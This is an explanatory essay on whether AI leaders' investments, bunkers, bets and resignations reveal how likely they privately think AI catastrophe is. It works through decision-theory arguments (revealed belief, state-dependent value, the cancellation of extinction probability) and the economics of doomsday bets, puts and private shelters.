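# Do AI leaders' private choices reveal what they believe about catastrophe?

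## The question and the argument behind it

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems say publicly that the technology could kill everyone. They keep building it, and several have become very rich by doing so. Reporters have written about their land, emergency supplies, shares, and plans for family and charity, and commentators treat these details as clues to what these leaders privately think. The question is whether an outsider can learn from private conduct how likely an AI leader thinks catastrophe is, and whether that ever differs from what the leader says publicly.

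### What the leaders have said

The best-known estimate comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. When an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)" in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In October 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) still gave his range as 10% to 25%. That article covers the company's share prospectus, which also warns of existential risk.

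P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Two people who both say 20% may therefore expect different things, and it is unclear which outcomes Amodei means by "really, really badly".

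Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), gave a more exact estimate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) prints the exchange. Because Hubinger specified an event and a period, his estimate is much easier to compare with conduct than Amodei's. However, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the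 current risk low and that the 10% concerns future systems without proper safeguards.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is included here mainly because in May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The statement, which Bove (2023) quotes in full in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from A.I." as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed it, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*. The statement gives no probability, and a signatory could have put the risk at 1% or at 50%, so it is a poor standard for judging anything Altman has done since.

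Elon Musk has put the chance of catastrophe as high as 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, says 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Amodei objects to them for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Both remarks matter when comparing a leader's number with how that leader lives, because the number may be a gut feeling and may describe a danger the leader expects to reduce.

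### Cheap talk and revealed belief

One reason to look past AI leaders' statements is that they lose little by giving a warning. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still inform. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a listener can learn more from it the closer the speaker's interests are to the listener's own. People disagree about how close those interests are when AI leaders warn the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) complains that speaking about risk gets his company accused of hype and "doomerism". That is a harm of a sort, but apparently not a financial one. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, describes investors who see the prospect of an apocalypse as rather good news for the shares. Insiders don't vouch for one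 another either. Amodei told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

A revealed belief is a probability that an observer infers from what a person does rather than what they say. Suppose a homeowner pays $1,000 a year for $50,000 of flood cover. If she cares only about her average gain in money, she must think the yearly chance of a flood is at least 2%, because at any lower chance the policy loses her money on average. But she may dislike uncertainty enough to pay the same premium at 1%. The observer therefore has to know her attitude to risk to infer the probability from her purchase.

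The phrase is easily confused with revealed preference, an idea that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Samuelson's shopper shows that she prefers one basket of goods by buying it when she could have afforded another. She knows what is in both baskets, so the inference doesn't depend on her beliefs. To infer a belief from a choice, an observer has to take the person's wants as known and work out the probability. A single choice rarely reveals both what someone wants and what they believe. Musk said in 2025 that AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it did not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone who feels that way might build AI whether he put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or 20%, and an observer who assumed he had ordinary wants would underestimate that probability.

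People often mix two other charges into this argument. One is hypocrisy, which is failing to live by the standard one proclaims or asking others to bear what one will not. Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, makes this charge by setting Altman's call for society to tolerate some harms from AI beside the private shelters of the technology elite. If that is a double standard, it is one whatever probability Altman privately gives to catastrophe. The other is weakness of will, when people judge that they should do one thing but do another. For example, lighting a cigarette does not show that a smoker doubts the link with cancer.

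Many ordinary people, like AI leaders, carry on as normal while saying that AI may destroy humanity. YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the typical reader of the Hubinger story going back to a chatbot within the hour. Part of the reason may be weakness of will, and part is surely the sensible thought that one person's abstention would change nothing. Either way, it would be odd to treat the same behaviour in an executive as an admission of disbelief.

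### The argument, step by step

Commentators seldom spell out how they get from a purchase or a shareholding to a belief. Written out, the inference needs four premises:

1. The person holds a belief about how likely catastrophe is.
2. The choice depends on that belief, so that a much higher or lower estimate would have led to a different choice.
3. Nothing else explains the choice as well.
4. The report of the choice is accurate.

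If all four hold, the choice is good evidence of the belief. If one fails, the evidence weakens or disappears.

The premise that there is a belief to find can be false. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know what his probabilities were on literal extinction, though he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. Studying Wolfe's finances would not reveal his probability of extinction, because he does not have one.

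More often, the choice doesn't depend on the belief. The decision to keep building, which people argue about most, is an example. Amodei argues that abstaining would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that a careful company can pull its rivals towards safer practice. These reasons don't require a low p(doom). An executive who puts the risk at 25% if her company stays in the race and 26% if it drops out has a reason to stay, and she would have the same reason if the figures were 5% and 6%. Her staying is evidence about the difference she sees between the two risks, but almost no evidence of how high she thinks the risk is. She may be wrong about the difference, or flattering herself, but neither would show that she secretly thinks the risk is negligible.

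Amodei writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If we take him at his word, his continued building is evidence that he thinks safe development is possible. That belief is compatible with a 25% chance that AI development goes very badly.

Rich people buy land, hire guards and set up foundations for many reasons, so these choices may have nothing to do with beliefs about catastrophe. The reports also vary in accuracy. Altman described his own emergency supplies to *The New Yorker* in 2016. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is often quoted as saying that the company would build a bunker before releasing human-level AI, but the remark comes from a journalist's account of what he told colleagues.

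### Four readings of the same lives

People who infer AI leaders' beliefs from their private choices reach opposite conclusions. Some infer hidden fear. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) presents the shelters and stockpiles of technology billionaires as a sign that AI has made them more frightened than ever. Coxon, writing as an insider, gave this reading some support when he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. Hidden fear is a more plausible explanation for leaders whose public statements are mild than for Amodei, who has publicly put the risk at 25%.

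Others argue that nobody who really expected the end would own large shareholdings and lead a settled family life, and infer that AI leaders do not believe their own warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company is winning the race and preparing to list on the stock market. Axios reports in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing", weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the whole story of AI doom. Salon (2024) had already complained that no group did more to speed up the race than the people who warned against it.

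This reading also has to explain why leaders would voice a fear they do not have. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers the usual explanations, which are that the warnings advertise the product's power, distract from present harms, or invite rules that shut out smaller rivals. He replies that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no company are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The point about timing is stronger. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent the worry to sell its shares. But a belief can fade as a person gets richer, and a record from 2016 cannot rule that out. The survey shows that the fear is common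 among people with less to gain, but not that any particular executive shares it.

A third group infers sincerity from sacrifice. Winnerman's *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (2026) argues that Coxon believed his warning so strongly that he walked away from his stock options. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) reports that he left about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to become his, and he said that he no longer had any motive to talk up the company's value. Drake Thomas, who is still at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but nobody can take up that offer, so it is weak evidence of what he believes. Zeteo's writers asked what he and his colleagues would do once the shares were worth billions.

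The sincerity reading does not imply that those who stay are unworried. Suppose one worried researcher in a hundred resigns and no unworried one does. A resignation is then very strong evidence of worry, but staying is almost no evidence of calm, because the other ninety-nine worried researchers stay too. Stanciuc reads the exchange between Coxon and Hubinger this way, as "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which both men think the danger is real but disagree about whether leaving helps.

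The remaining view is that such facts show almost nothing. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the financial case for this view. It describes an investor who bets on a crash and loses the money during record growth from 2028 to 2030. A rogue AI then brings about collapse in 2032, so the investor is ruined despite being right about the catastrophe. Someone with children to provide for has even less reason to make such a bet. If the believer's best financial plan looks like everyone else's, an ordinary portfolio doesn't show that its owner is a non-believer.

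Another point in the sceptics' favour is that the other readings can easily be made to fit any fact. Commentators can take the purchase of a remote ranch as a sign that a leader is afraid, or the purchase of a house in the city as a sign that he does not believe his own warnings. Conduct is evidence for a belief only if the opposite conduct would have counted against it, and commentators rarely say in advance what conduct would count against the belief they infer.

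### Extinction, collapse and personal danger

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three hazards that call for different behavior. In extinction, everyone dies. In a survivable collapse, society breaks down but some people survive. Personal danger is an attack on or threat to one person or family while the rest of the world goes on as before.

A person who feared only extinction would have no reason to buy land or gold or build a shelter, because none of these would protect them. They might instead work to prevent extinction or spend more time with family. Food, generators, medicine and a place far from cities are useful in a collapse that people could survive. Guards, walls and a secure room protect against personal danger, which the very rich and very famous face whether or not they work on AI.

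The public statements do not all concern the same hazard either. Hubinger's 10% is about extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". Because that outcome leaves survivors, a remote house stocked with food would make some sense for someone with Christiano's worry, but none for someone worried only about extinction. A leader could consistently put extinction at 25% and own no shelter, while a neighbour who thinks AI is harmless could build one for the next pandemic. Confusing these hazards also weakens Huxiu's allegation of a double standard, because the harms Altman asked society to tolerate were hacking, scams and misuse of the technology, and a bunker does not protect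 against scams.

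## When a choice can reveal a belief, and when it cannot

For about a century, philosophers and economists have tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices, mostly by using bets. A bet suits this purpose because the bettor is trying to profit from what she thinks will happen, not to change it. If she prefers more money to less, and would rather have $100 if it rains tomorrow than $100 if it snows, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. This method would be very useful for judging people whose warnings may not reflect what they believe. But it mostly fails for extinction, for a reason theorists identified long before the current debate about AI risk.

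### Reading probabilities off bets

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out the method in 1926. He began with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference in itself to the person. For most people, a coin landing heads is an example. If someone prefers a holiday to a book, but doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails or the other way round, she must give heads a probability of one half, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explain. Ramsey then used such even bets to measure how much she values other things, and used those values to work out her other probabilities. If she is indifferent between a certain prize worth 30 on her scale and a gamble that gives her a prize worth 100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, her probability of rain is 30%.

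The American statistician Leonard Savage published the version that most economists use in 1954. His subject chooses between acts, each of which gives her a prize that depends on the state of the world. If she would rather stake a prize on event A than on event B, she thinks A is more probable. Savage needed several postulates to turn such comparisons into a single set of probabilities, and two of them matter here. First, if she prefers one prize to another in general, she must still prefer it supposing that a particular event has happened, provided she thinks the event possible. Second, changing the size of the prize must not change which event she would rather bet on. Both postulates express the idea that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens.

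### When money is worth less in one outcome

The *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) describes an awkward case in which a Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) develops the case by making Smith a surgeon who understands the procedure. His wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

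Suppose Smith thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die, but he would enjoy everything half as much if she died. A $100 prize is then worth twice as much to him if she lives as if she dies. He therefore bets as if her survival were twice as likely as her death, and the decision theorist wrongly concludes that he thinks her chance of survival is two thirds. Now suppose that nothing would matter to him if she died. He would never bet a cent on her death, and the decision theorist would conclude that he thinks it impossible. In both cases Smith obeys all of Savage's postulates, so the decision theorist cannot tell from his choices that the conclusion is wrong.

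Economists call this problem state-dependent value, because money, or anything else, may be worth more in some outcomes than in others. Any set of choices can be explained equally well by different beliefs, if we halve the probability of some event relative to the others and double the value of money if it happens. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane discussed this ambiguity in 1990. Baccelli concludes that bets alone support only one safe inference, which is that someone who will pay for a prize that arrives only if an event happens does not think the event impossible.

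Savage replied that theorists should describe the prizes more fully, so that Smith chooses between "$50 and she lived" and "$50 and she died" rather than between sums of money. That removes the inconsistency, but Smith must then consider absurd options, such as one that gives him "$50 and she lived" even if the operation fails.

Another approach is to measure the value of money separately. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes axioms that yield both probabilities and values when the value of a prize depends on the outcome. In a simpler version that Baccelli describes, the theorist has Smith rank imaginary lotteries with stated odds, for example a 30% chance that his wife lives and he has $50. Because the odds are part of the lottery, his ranking reflects only how much he values each result. Comparing it with his real bets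 then gives his probabilities. But nobody can offer Smith a 30% chance that his wife lives, so the method has to rely on what he says he would prefer as well as on what he does. Even then, for the husband to whom nothing would matter, the method can show that he refuses the bet because money would be worthless to him, but it can't recover the probability. Extinction is like this case, except that nobody would be left to have any view of the money.

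Drèze raised a separate difficulty that also applies to AI executives. An archer who would win $100 by missing a target may miss on purpose, so his willingness to take the bet is weak evidence about his skill. AI executives have some influence over whether AI causes a catastrophe. If one of them bet on disaster, observers would have to consider what he now wanted to happen as well as what he expected.

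### Why p cancels

With a little algebra, the problem becomes much more specific for investments. Let p be the probability that extinction comes before an investor can spend the proceeds. Let R be what each dollar invested grows to if humanity survives, and let u′ be the value to her of one more dollar at that time. A dollar is worth nothing after extinction, so a dollar invested now is worth

(1 − p) × R × u′ + p × 0 = (1 − p) × R × u′.

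Now suppose she compares asset A with asset B. She prefers A if

(1 − p) × R(A) × u′ > (1 − p) × R(B) × u′.

The factors (1 − p) and u′ appear on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel, and she prefers A if it pays more in the worlds where she survives. If shares would triple her money and bonds would grow it by half, shares are worth twice as much to her as bonds, whether p is 1% or 90%. The same holds when returns are uncertain, because (1 − p) still multiplies the average over surviving worlds on each side. An observer who sees her buy shares learns something about the returns she expects if humanity survives, but nothing about p.

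The probability of extinction does matter when someone chooses between spending now and saving for later. A dollar spent today is worth its full value, while a dollar saved is worth (1 − p) × R × u′. Someone who thinks extinction is likely therefore has a reason to spend more, borrow more and save less for retirement. The probability also matters when someone chooses between investments that pay out at different dates. If the hazard rate, the chance per year that extinction happens given that it has not happened yet, is 5%, there is a 90% chance of being alive to collect in two years and a 49% chance in fourteen.

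Even these choices are hard to interpret. The observer needs to know how patient the person is and how much an extra dollar would improve their life now compared with later. A billionaire can already buy whatever he wants, so an extra dollar would improve his life very little at either date, and he might hardly change his spending even if he thought catastrophe was much more likely.

### Catastrophes that leave time to spend

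p cancels out only if money is useless in the bad outcome and there is no earlier period when markets have reacted but people can still spend money. If AI causes trouble slowly, some assets will pay out while it unfolds, and p no longer cancels out.

Suppose that $1 in an index fund becomes $1.50 if all goes well and 50 cents in a panic that precedes extinction. A $1 crash contract returns $10 in the panic and nothing otherwise. Suppose too that an extra dollar is as valuable in the panic as in good times. If a panic always precedes extinction, the contract is the better purchase for anyone who puts p above about 14%. If a panic comes first in only one case out of four, the threshold is 39%. If extinction always comes without warning, the fund is the better purchase even for someone who puts p at 99%. Someone who doesn't buy the contract might therefore have a low p, or might doubt that a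 panic would come first.

The cancellation also fails if disaster strikes the company before it strikes everyone else. An AI system might cause a terrible accident, after which governments close the laboratory that built it. People survive and money still has value, but the company's shares are worth very little. Someone who thinks this is likely has a reason to own less of the company, so a large voluntary holding is some evidence that the owner doesn't think a survivable disaster of this kind is likely. It doesn't show what the owner thinks about extinction.

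### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

People occasionally bet on the end of the world. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for many years that AI will probably kill everyone. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect after an extinction. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date, so Yudkowsky would owe the money even after a collapse that killed half of humanity (Caplan, 2017).

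This is a choice between now and later, so p stays in the calculation. Let r be Yudkowsky's real discount rate, the percentage by which he values money less for each year he has to wait, after allowing for inflation. Leaving aside any other motive, he should accept if

100 ≥ (1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + r)¹³,

which means that p must be at least 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2. The table gives the result for several discount rates. It also covers a second bet on the same pattern, which Caplan made in 2026 with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The calculation treats that bet as lasting four years, though it is slightly shorter.

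| Real discount rate | Lowest p that justifies accepting in 2017 | Lowest p that justifies accepting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | any p | 27% |

The 2017 bet fits almost any belief about extinction, depending on how patient Yudkowsky is. If he discounts the future at about 5.5% a year, the lowest probability of extinction that would justify his side of the bet falls to zero, which is why Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The two men could even agree about the risk. If both put extinction at 10%, but Yudkowsky discounted the future at 5% and Caplan at 2%, both would expect to gain from the bet.

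The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. The same cancellation applies to a choice between Caplan's money and a bank's. The borrower escapes repaying either one if humanity dies out, so he should take the cheaper loan. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed for 13 years at a real rate below 5.5%, no value of p would explain why he preferred Caplan's offer.

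Yudkowsky explained in the same comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match between a computer and a champion and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival, and he wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability. The algebra gives a precise range for his belief, but by his account that belief had little to do with his choice to bet.

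*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) gives better evidence, because the discount rate matters much less over four years. Unless Colbourn is very impatient or couldn't borrow elsewhere, his acceptance suggests his p is at least a quarter. But he may also have wanted the publicity, and $250 is not much to pay for it.

One of Caplan's readers reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Discounting aside, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought the chance of that outcome was 1% or less. But his estimate might have been that low because he thought such AI was unlikely to arrive or because he expected it to kill everyone, and we can't tell which from the bet.

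Bets on what happens before or instead of extinction are easier to settle. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a $5,000 bet with Karnofsky, a philanthropist who suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is unsure whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins if, by the end of 2044, Caplan finds it plausible that at least one of a list of dramatic changes has occurred. The result will show who was right about how much AI matters to the economy, but not how likely extinction was.

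### Put your money where your mouth is

Caplan thinks people who believe in doom should borrow much more than they do. He writes that they would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years if they took their own view seriously, but he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

How much they should borrow depends heavily on the probability they assign to extinction. Someone who comes to think there is a 90% chance of extinction within ten years should accept an interest rate on a ten-year loan about 26 percentage points higher than she normally would, because she will probably never repay it. A person who says 90% but won't borrow at ordinary rates needs to explain why. At 25% the extra is only about 3 points, and at 10% about 1. A bank's profit margin could easily be larger than that. Hubinger's estimate was above 10% over a decade and Amodei's was 25% with no time period, so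 Caplan's test provides little evidence against either of them.

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a different version of the argument on the blog Marginal Revolution. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he complained that AI worriers who pride themselves on thinking in probabilities had never seriously considered being "short the market", or holding investments that gain when prices fall. They could sell borrowed shares and buy them back later at a lower price, or buy put options, contracts that pay if a price drops below a set level before a set date. Puts are cheap if that level is far below today's price. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's money invested as usual. If the worry proves wrong, the buyer can treat the cost as insurance she didn't need.

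Cowen was responding to the British writer Tom Chivers, who had given what is probably the most common answer. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so betting on a fall would usually lose money, and in the unlikely case that AI kills everyone the bet would be useless. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) found that the worriers' investment advice to him had been mostly bullish, including buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic for the stock. They think AI will be extremely powerful and might therefore kill people, and for an investor the power matters more than the danger. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the worriers' portfolios look so much like the optimists', but the cancellation result makes this less embarrassing, since people who agree about returns in the worlds where humanity survives ought to invest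 alike.

Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a stage when the danger is obvious but people are still alive. Prices would fall then, and the buyer could profit. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he adds that anyone who denies this is predicting that the evidence will never persuade more investors than it already has. He takes that as a sign of a weak argument.

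This is a good challenge to people who expect a visible decline, but it is weaker than it looks against those who expect a sudden end. Investors newly convinced of sudden extinction have no reason to switch from shares to other assets with the same horizon. They do have a reason to save less, which would push up interest rates, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue. Higher rates tend to lower share prices, so Cowen is partly right. But the same investors may also expect very large profits from AI first, so share prices could rise even as more people came to fear extinction.

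In *How to Stay Solvent Longer Than the Market Can Stay Irrational*, on Econlib, Caplan argues that an investor who is right about a crash but bets on it too early can survive by selling a fixed $10,000 of shares short each year. In his example, the market stands at 100 but is really worth 50. The short seller loses $2,000 in a year when prices rise 20%, but gains $5,000 if prices drop to 50 in the first year, $5,833 if they drop to 50 in the second, and $6,528 in the third.

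The strategy is still expensive. With those numbers, it makes money on average only if the chance of a crash is above 29% in the first year and above 23% in the third. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is roughly 1% a year, so someone who believes in that risk should not follow Caplan's plan even if she is certain that a crash would come before extinction. Puts suit her better. They pay in any crash, including ones unconnected with AI, so an extra 1% risk a year could double their value to her if the price reflected a 1% risk. Whether they are a bargain depends on how much sellers charge above the average payout and how often extinction would come with a warning.

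She would also have to collect the money and find a use for it. In a short panic, with exchanges closed or banks failing, she may never be able to turn a paper profit into cash. Cowen suggests giving the gains to poor people in Somalia over the remaining years, which is a fair answer unless only weeks remain, when hardly anyone could do much with the money.

Odd behaviour can also damage a person's credibility. A researcher who empties her pension and borrows heavily to travel before an expected catastrophe will find it harder to persuade a minister to take her seriously. That is a reasonable defence against Caplan's advice to borrow, but not against Cowen's argument, because nobody sees the puts in a brokerage account. Executives face a greater risk, since a report that the head of an AI company was betting on a crash would be a scandal. US law also forbids directors and officers of a listed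 company to sell its shares short.

Cowen infers from worriers' failure to buy puts that they know, deep down, that "it really won't be that bad". But plenty of people who accept that stock markets crash every decade or so never buy puts either, out of inertia or unfamiliarity, and nobody concludes that they secretly think crashes are impossible. The inference is stronger for someone who publicly expects a gradual, visible catastrophe within a few years, understands finance and has money to spare. If she hasn't bought some protection, that is modest evidence that she puts the chance of such a catastrophe lower than she says. Amodei's "really, really badly" might include outcomes of that kind, so it is fair to ask him whether he has bought any. Outsiders can't check, however, because executives don't have to disclose puts on a broad market index.

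## Bunkers and retreats: what disaster preparation insures against

A bunker is a poor clue to what its owner expects from AI. A very rich person needs to believe in only a small chance of disaster before a bunker is worth the money, and AI is just one of many disasters it might be for. In principle, a bunker should be a better clue than a portfolio. Unlike a share or a put, it is useful during the catastrophe itself and doesn't depend on a working bank or a buyer, so the probability of disaster affects whether it is worth buying.

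### What a shelter is worth to someone very rich

Let p be the chance that one of the disasters a shelter covers will happen while the owner has it. Let q be the chance that the shelter then works, V the value in money that the owner puts on surviving, and C the cost. The shelter is worth buying if

p × q × V > C.

Suppose a shelter costs $5 million, works half the time, and protects a life that its owner values at $1 billion. Buying it is then worthwhile if p, the probability of a disaster that would otherwise kill the owner, exceeds 5 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 1%.

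A billion dollars for one life is far more than the roughly $13 million the US Department of Transportation uses when it decides whether a safety measure is worth the expense. At $13 million, the shelter would make sense only if p were above 77%. But what people will pay to stay alive depends on how much they have. Five million dollars is 0.0025% of a $200 billion fortune, the same share as $2.50 for someone with $100,000. Most people would spend $2.50 on a 1-in-200 chance of saving their life.

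Shelter prices vary widely. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (2022), the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff describes a Texas firm, Rising S, that charges $40,000 for a small steel hideout and $8.3 million for a model with a pool and a bowling lane. A converted missile silo in Kansas sold whole-floor apartments for about $3 million each, with food and fuel for 75 people, according to Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. RTÉ's *Bunker Mentality* reports that the Swiss company Oppidum builds private bunkers for up to $100 million. The table shows how likely disaster must be to justify each purchase if the buyer values survival at $1 billion.

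| Shelter | Price | Lowest p if it works half the time | Lowest p if it works one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising S, smallest | $40,000 | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| Kansas silo apartment | $3m | 0.6% | 6% |
| Rising S, largest | $8.3m | 1.7% | 17% |
| Oppidum, most expensive | $100m | 20% | never worth it |

The last column may be closer to the truth. Rushkoff thinks a bunker would probably fail, because a sealed indoor farm can't replace a contaminated crop and a private island depends on deliveries by sea and air. *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now* (Mendoza, 2024) reports that experts regard private bunkers as basically useless in a nuclear strike. One billionaire's former bodyguard told the BBC (*Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?*) that in a disaster, the security team's first priority would be to get rid of the boss and take the bunker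 for themselves.

Experts' doubts about bunkers make the purchase harder to interpret. A buyer who trusts the brochure may think disaster very unlikely, while one who shares those doubts and buys the same bunker anyway must be far more worried. Other buyers may not be weighing the odds at all. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley billionaires are preparing for the apocalypse* reported in 2017 that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman compared this sort of purchase to owning a safety blanket.

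It also matters which disasters make up p. Suppose a buyer puts nuclear war, a terrible pandemic and violent unrest at 1% each, and thinks the shelter would work half the time in any of them. The shelter then has about a 1.5% chance of saving him, which is worth $15 million to him at the same value of survival, so he would buy it for $5 million even if he weren't worried about AI. If he also thinks there is a 25% chance that AI kills everyone, that belief slightly lowers the shelter's value, because no shelter works against extinction and humanity may be gone before the war or the pandemic arrives. But a 10% chance that AI causes a collapse that people could survive would add about $50 million.

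### How many people prepare, and for what

Plenty of people prepare for disasters without any view about AI. RTÉ cites a study by FEMA, the US emergency agency, which estimated that 20 million Americans, about 6% of the population, class themselves as preppers, meaning that they have made specific preparations for a disaster. Most own things like tinned food and generators, which RTÉ points out is mostly common sense in a country with hurricanes and wildfires. Nobody has a good count of bunkers. Bradley Garrett, who studies them, says in 99% Invisible's *The Doom Boom* that a suburban family may well live next to one without knowing it.

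In a widely quoted estimate, Hoffman told Evan Osnos of *The New Yorker* in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance", according to domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017). This was one well-connected investor's guess, and his category was loose enough to include houses in New Zealand. He also said the decision to buy such insurance paralleled the decision to buy a holiday home. A luxury estate agent quoted in NZEdge's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* said that none of his clients say they are preparing for the end of the world.

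If Hoffman was even roughly right, owning a retreat is weak evidence of what any one billionaire believes about AI. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose every billionaire who is frightened of AI owns a retreat, and so do half of those who are calm about it. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and an observer who thought it 30% likely that a particular billionaire was frightened should raise that to about 46% on learning that he owns one. The true ratio must be lower, because some frightened billionaires surely don't own a retreat, especially those who fear extinction.

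Osnos also asked the preppers what they were afraid of, and they seldom named AI first. He told Fresh Air that they worried about pandemics, an earthquake on the San Andreas fault and civil unrest, and that they thought more about the aftermath of a crisis than its cause. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, had eye surgery so that he wouldn't depend on contact lenses if supplies stopped, and kept food, guns and motorcycles for leaving town. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook employee, bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest during the 2016 election campaign and took generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition there because he thought American society was losing what held it together. Another technology executive worried that grocery deliveries depend on satellite navigation, which depends in part on the internet, which has weak points.

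AI did come up, but as a cause of public anger. Osnos described a quiet, constant conversation in Silicon Valley about what would happen when people who had lost their jobs to automation turned on those who had built it. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal who disapproves of survivalism, summed up the fear as "the pitchforks". Someone who stocks a ranch for that reason fears unrest that AI may cause, and may think it will happen because AI does exactly what its makers want.

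Rushkoff's story has even less to do with p(doom). He went to a desert resort to give a talk and found five men from technology investing and hedge funds, at least two of them billionaires, who wanted his advice on surviving "the event", their term for environmental collapse, unrest, a nuclear explosion, a solar storm, an unstoppable virus or a malicious hack. Their list did not include misaligned AI. One of them had nearly finished his bunker and wanted to know how to keep control of his guards once money was worthless. The men discussed replacing the guards with robots if the technology arrived in time. Rushkoff doesn't name the men, so nobody can ask them about it.

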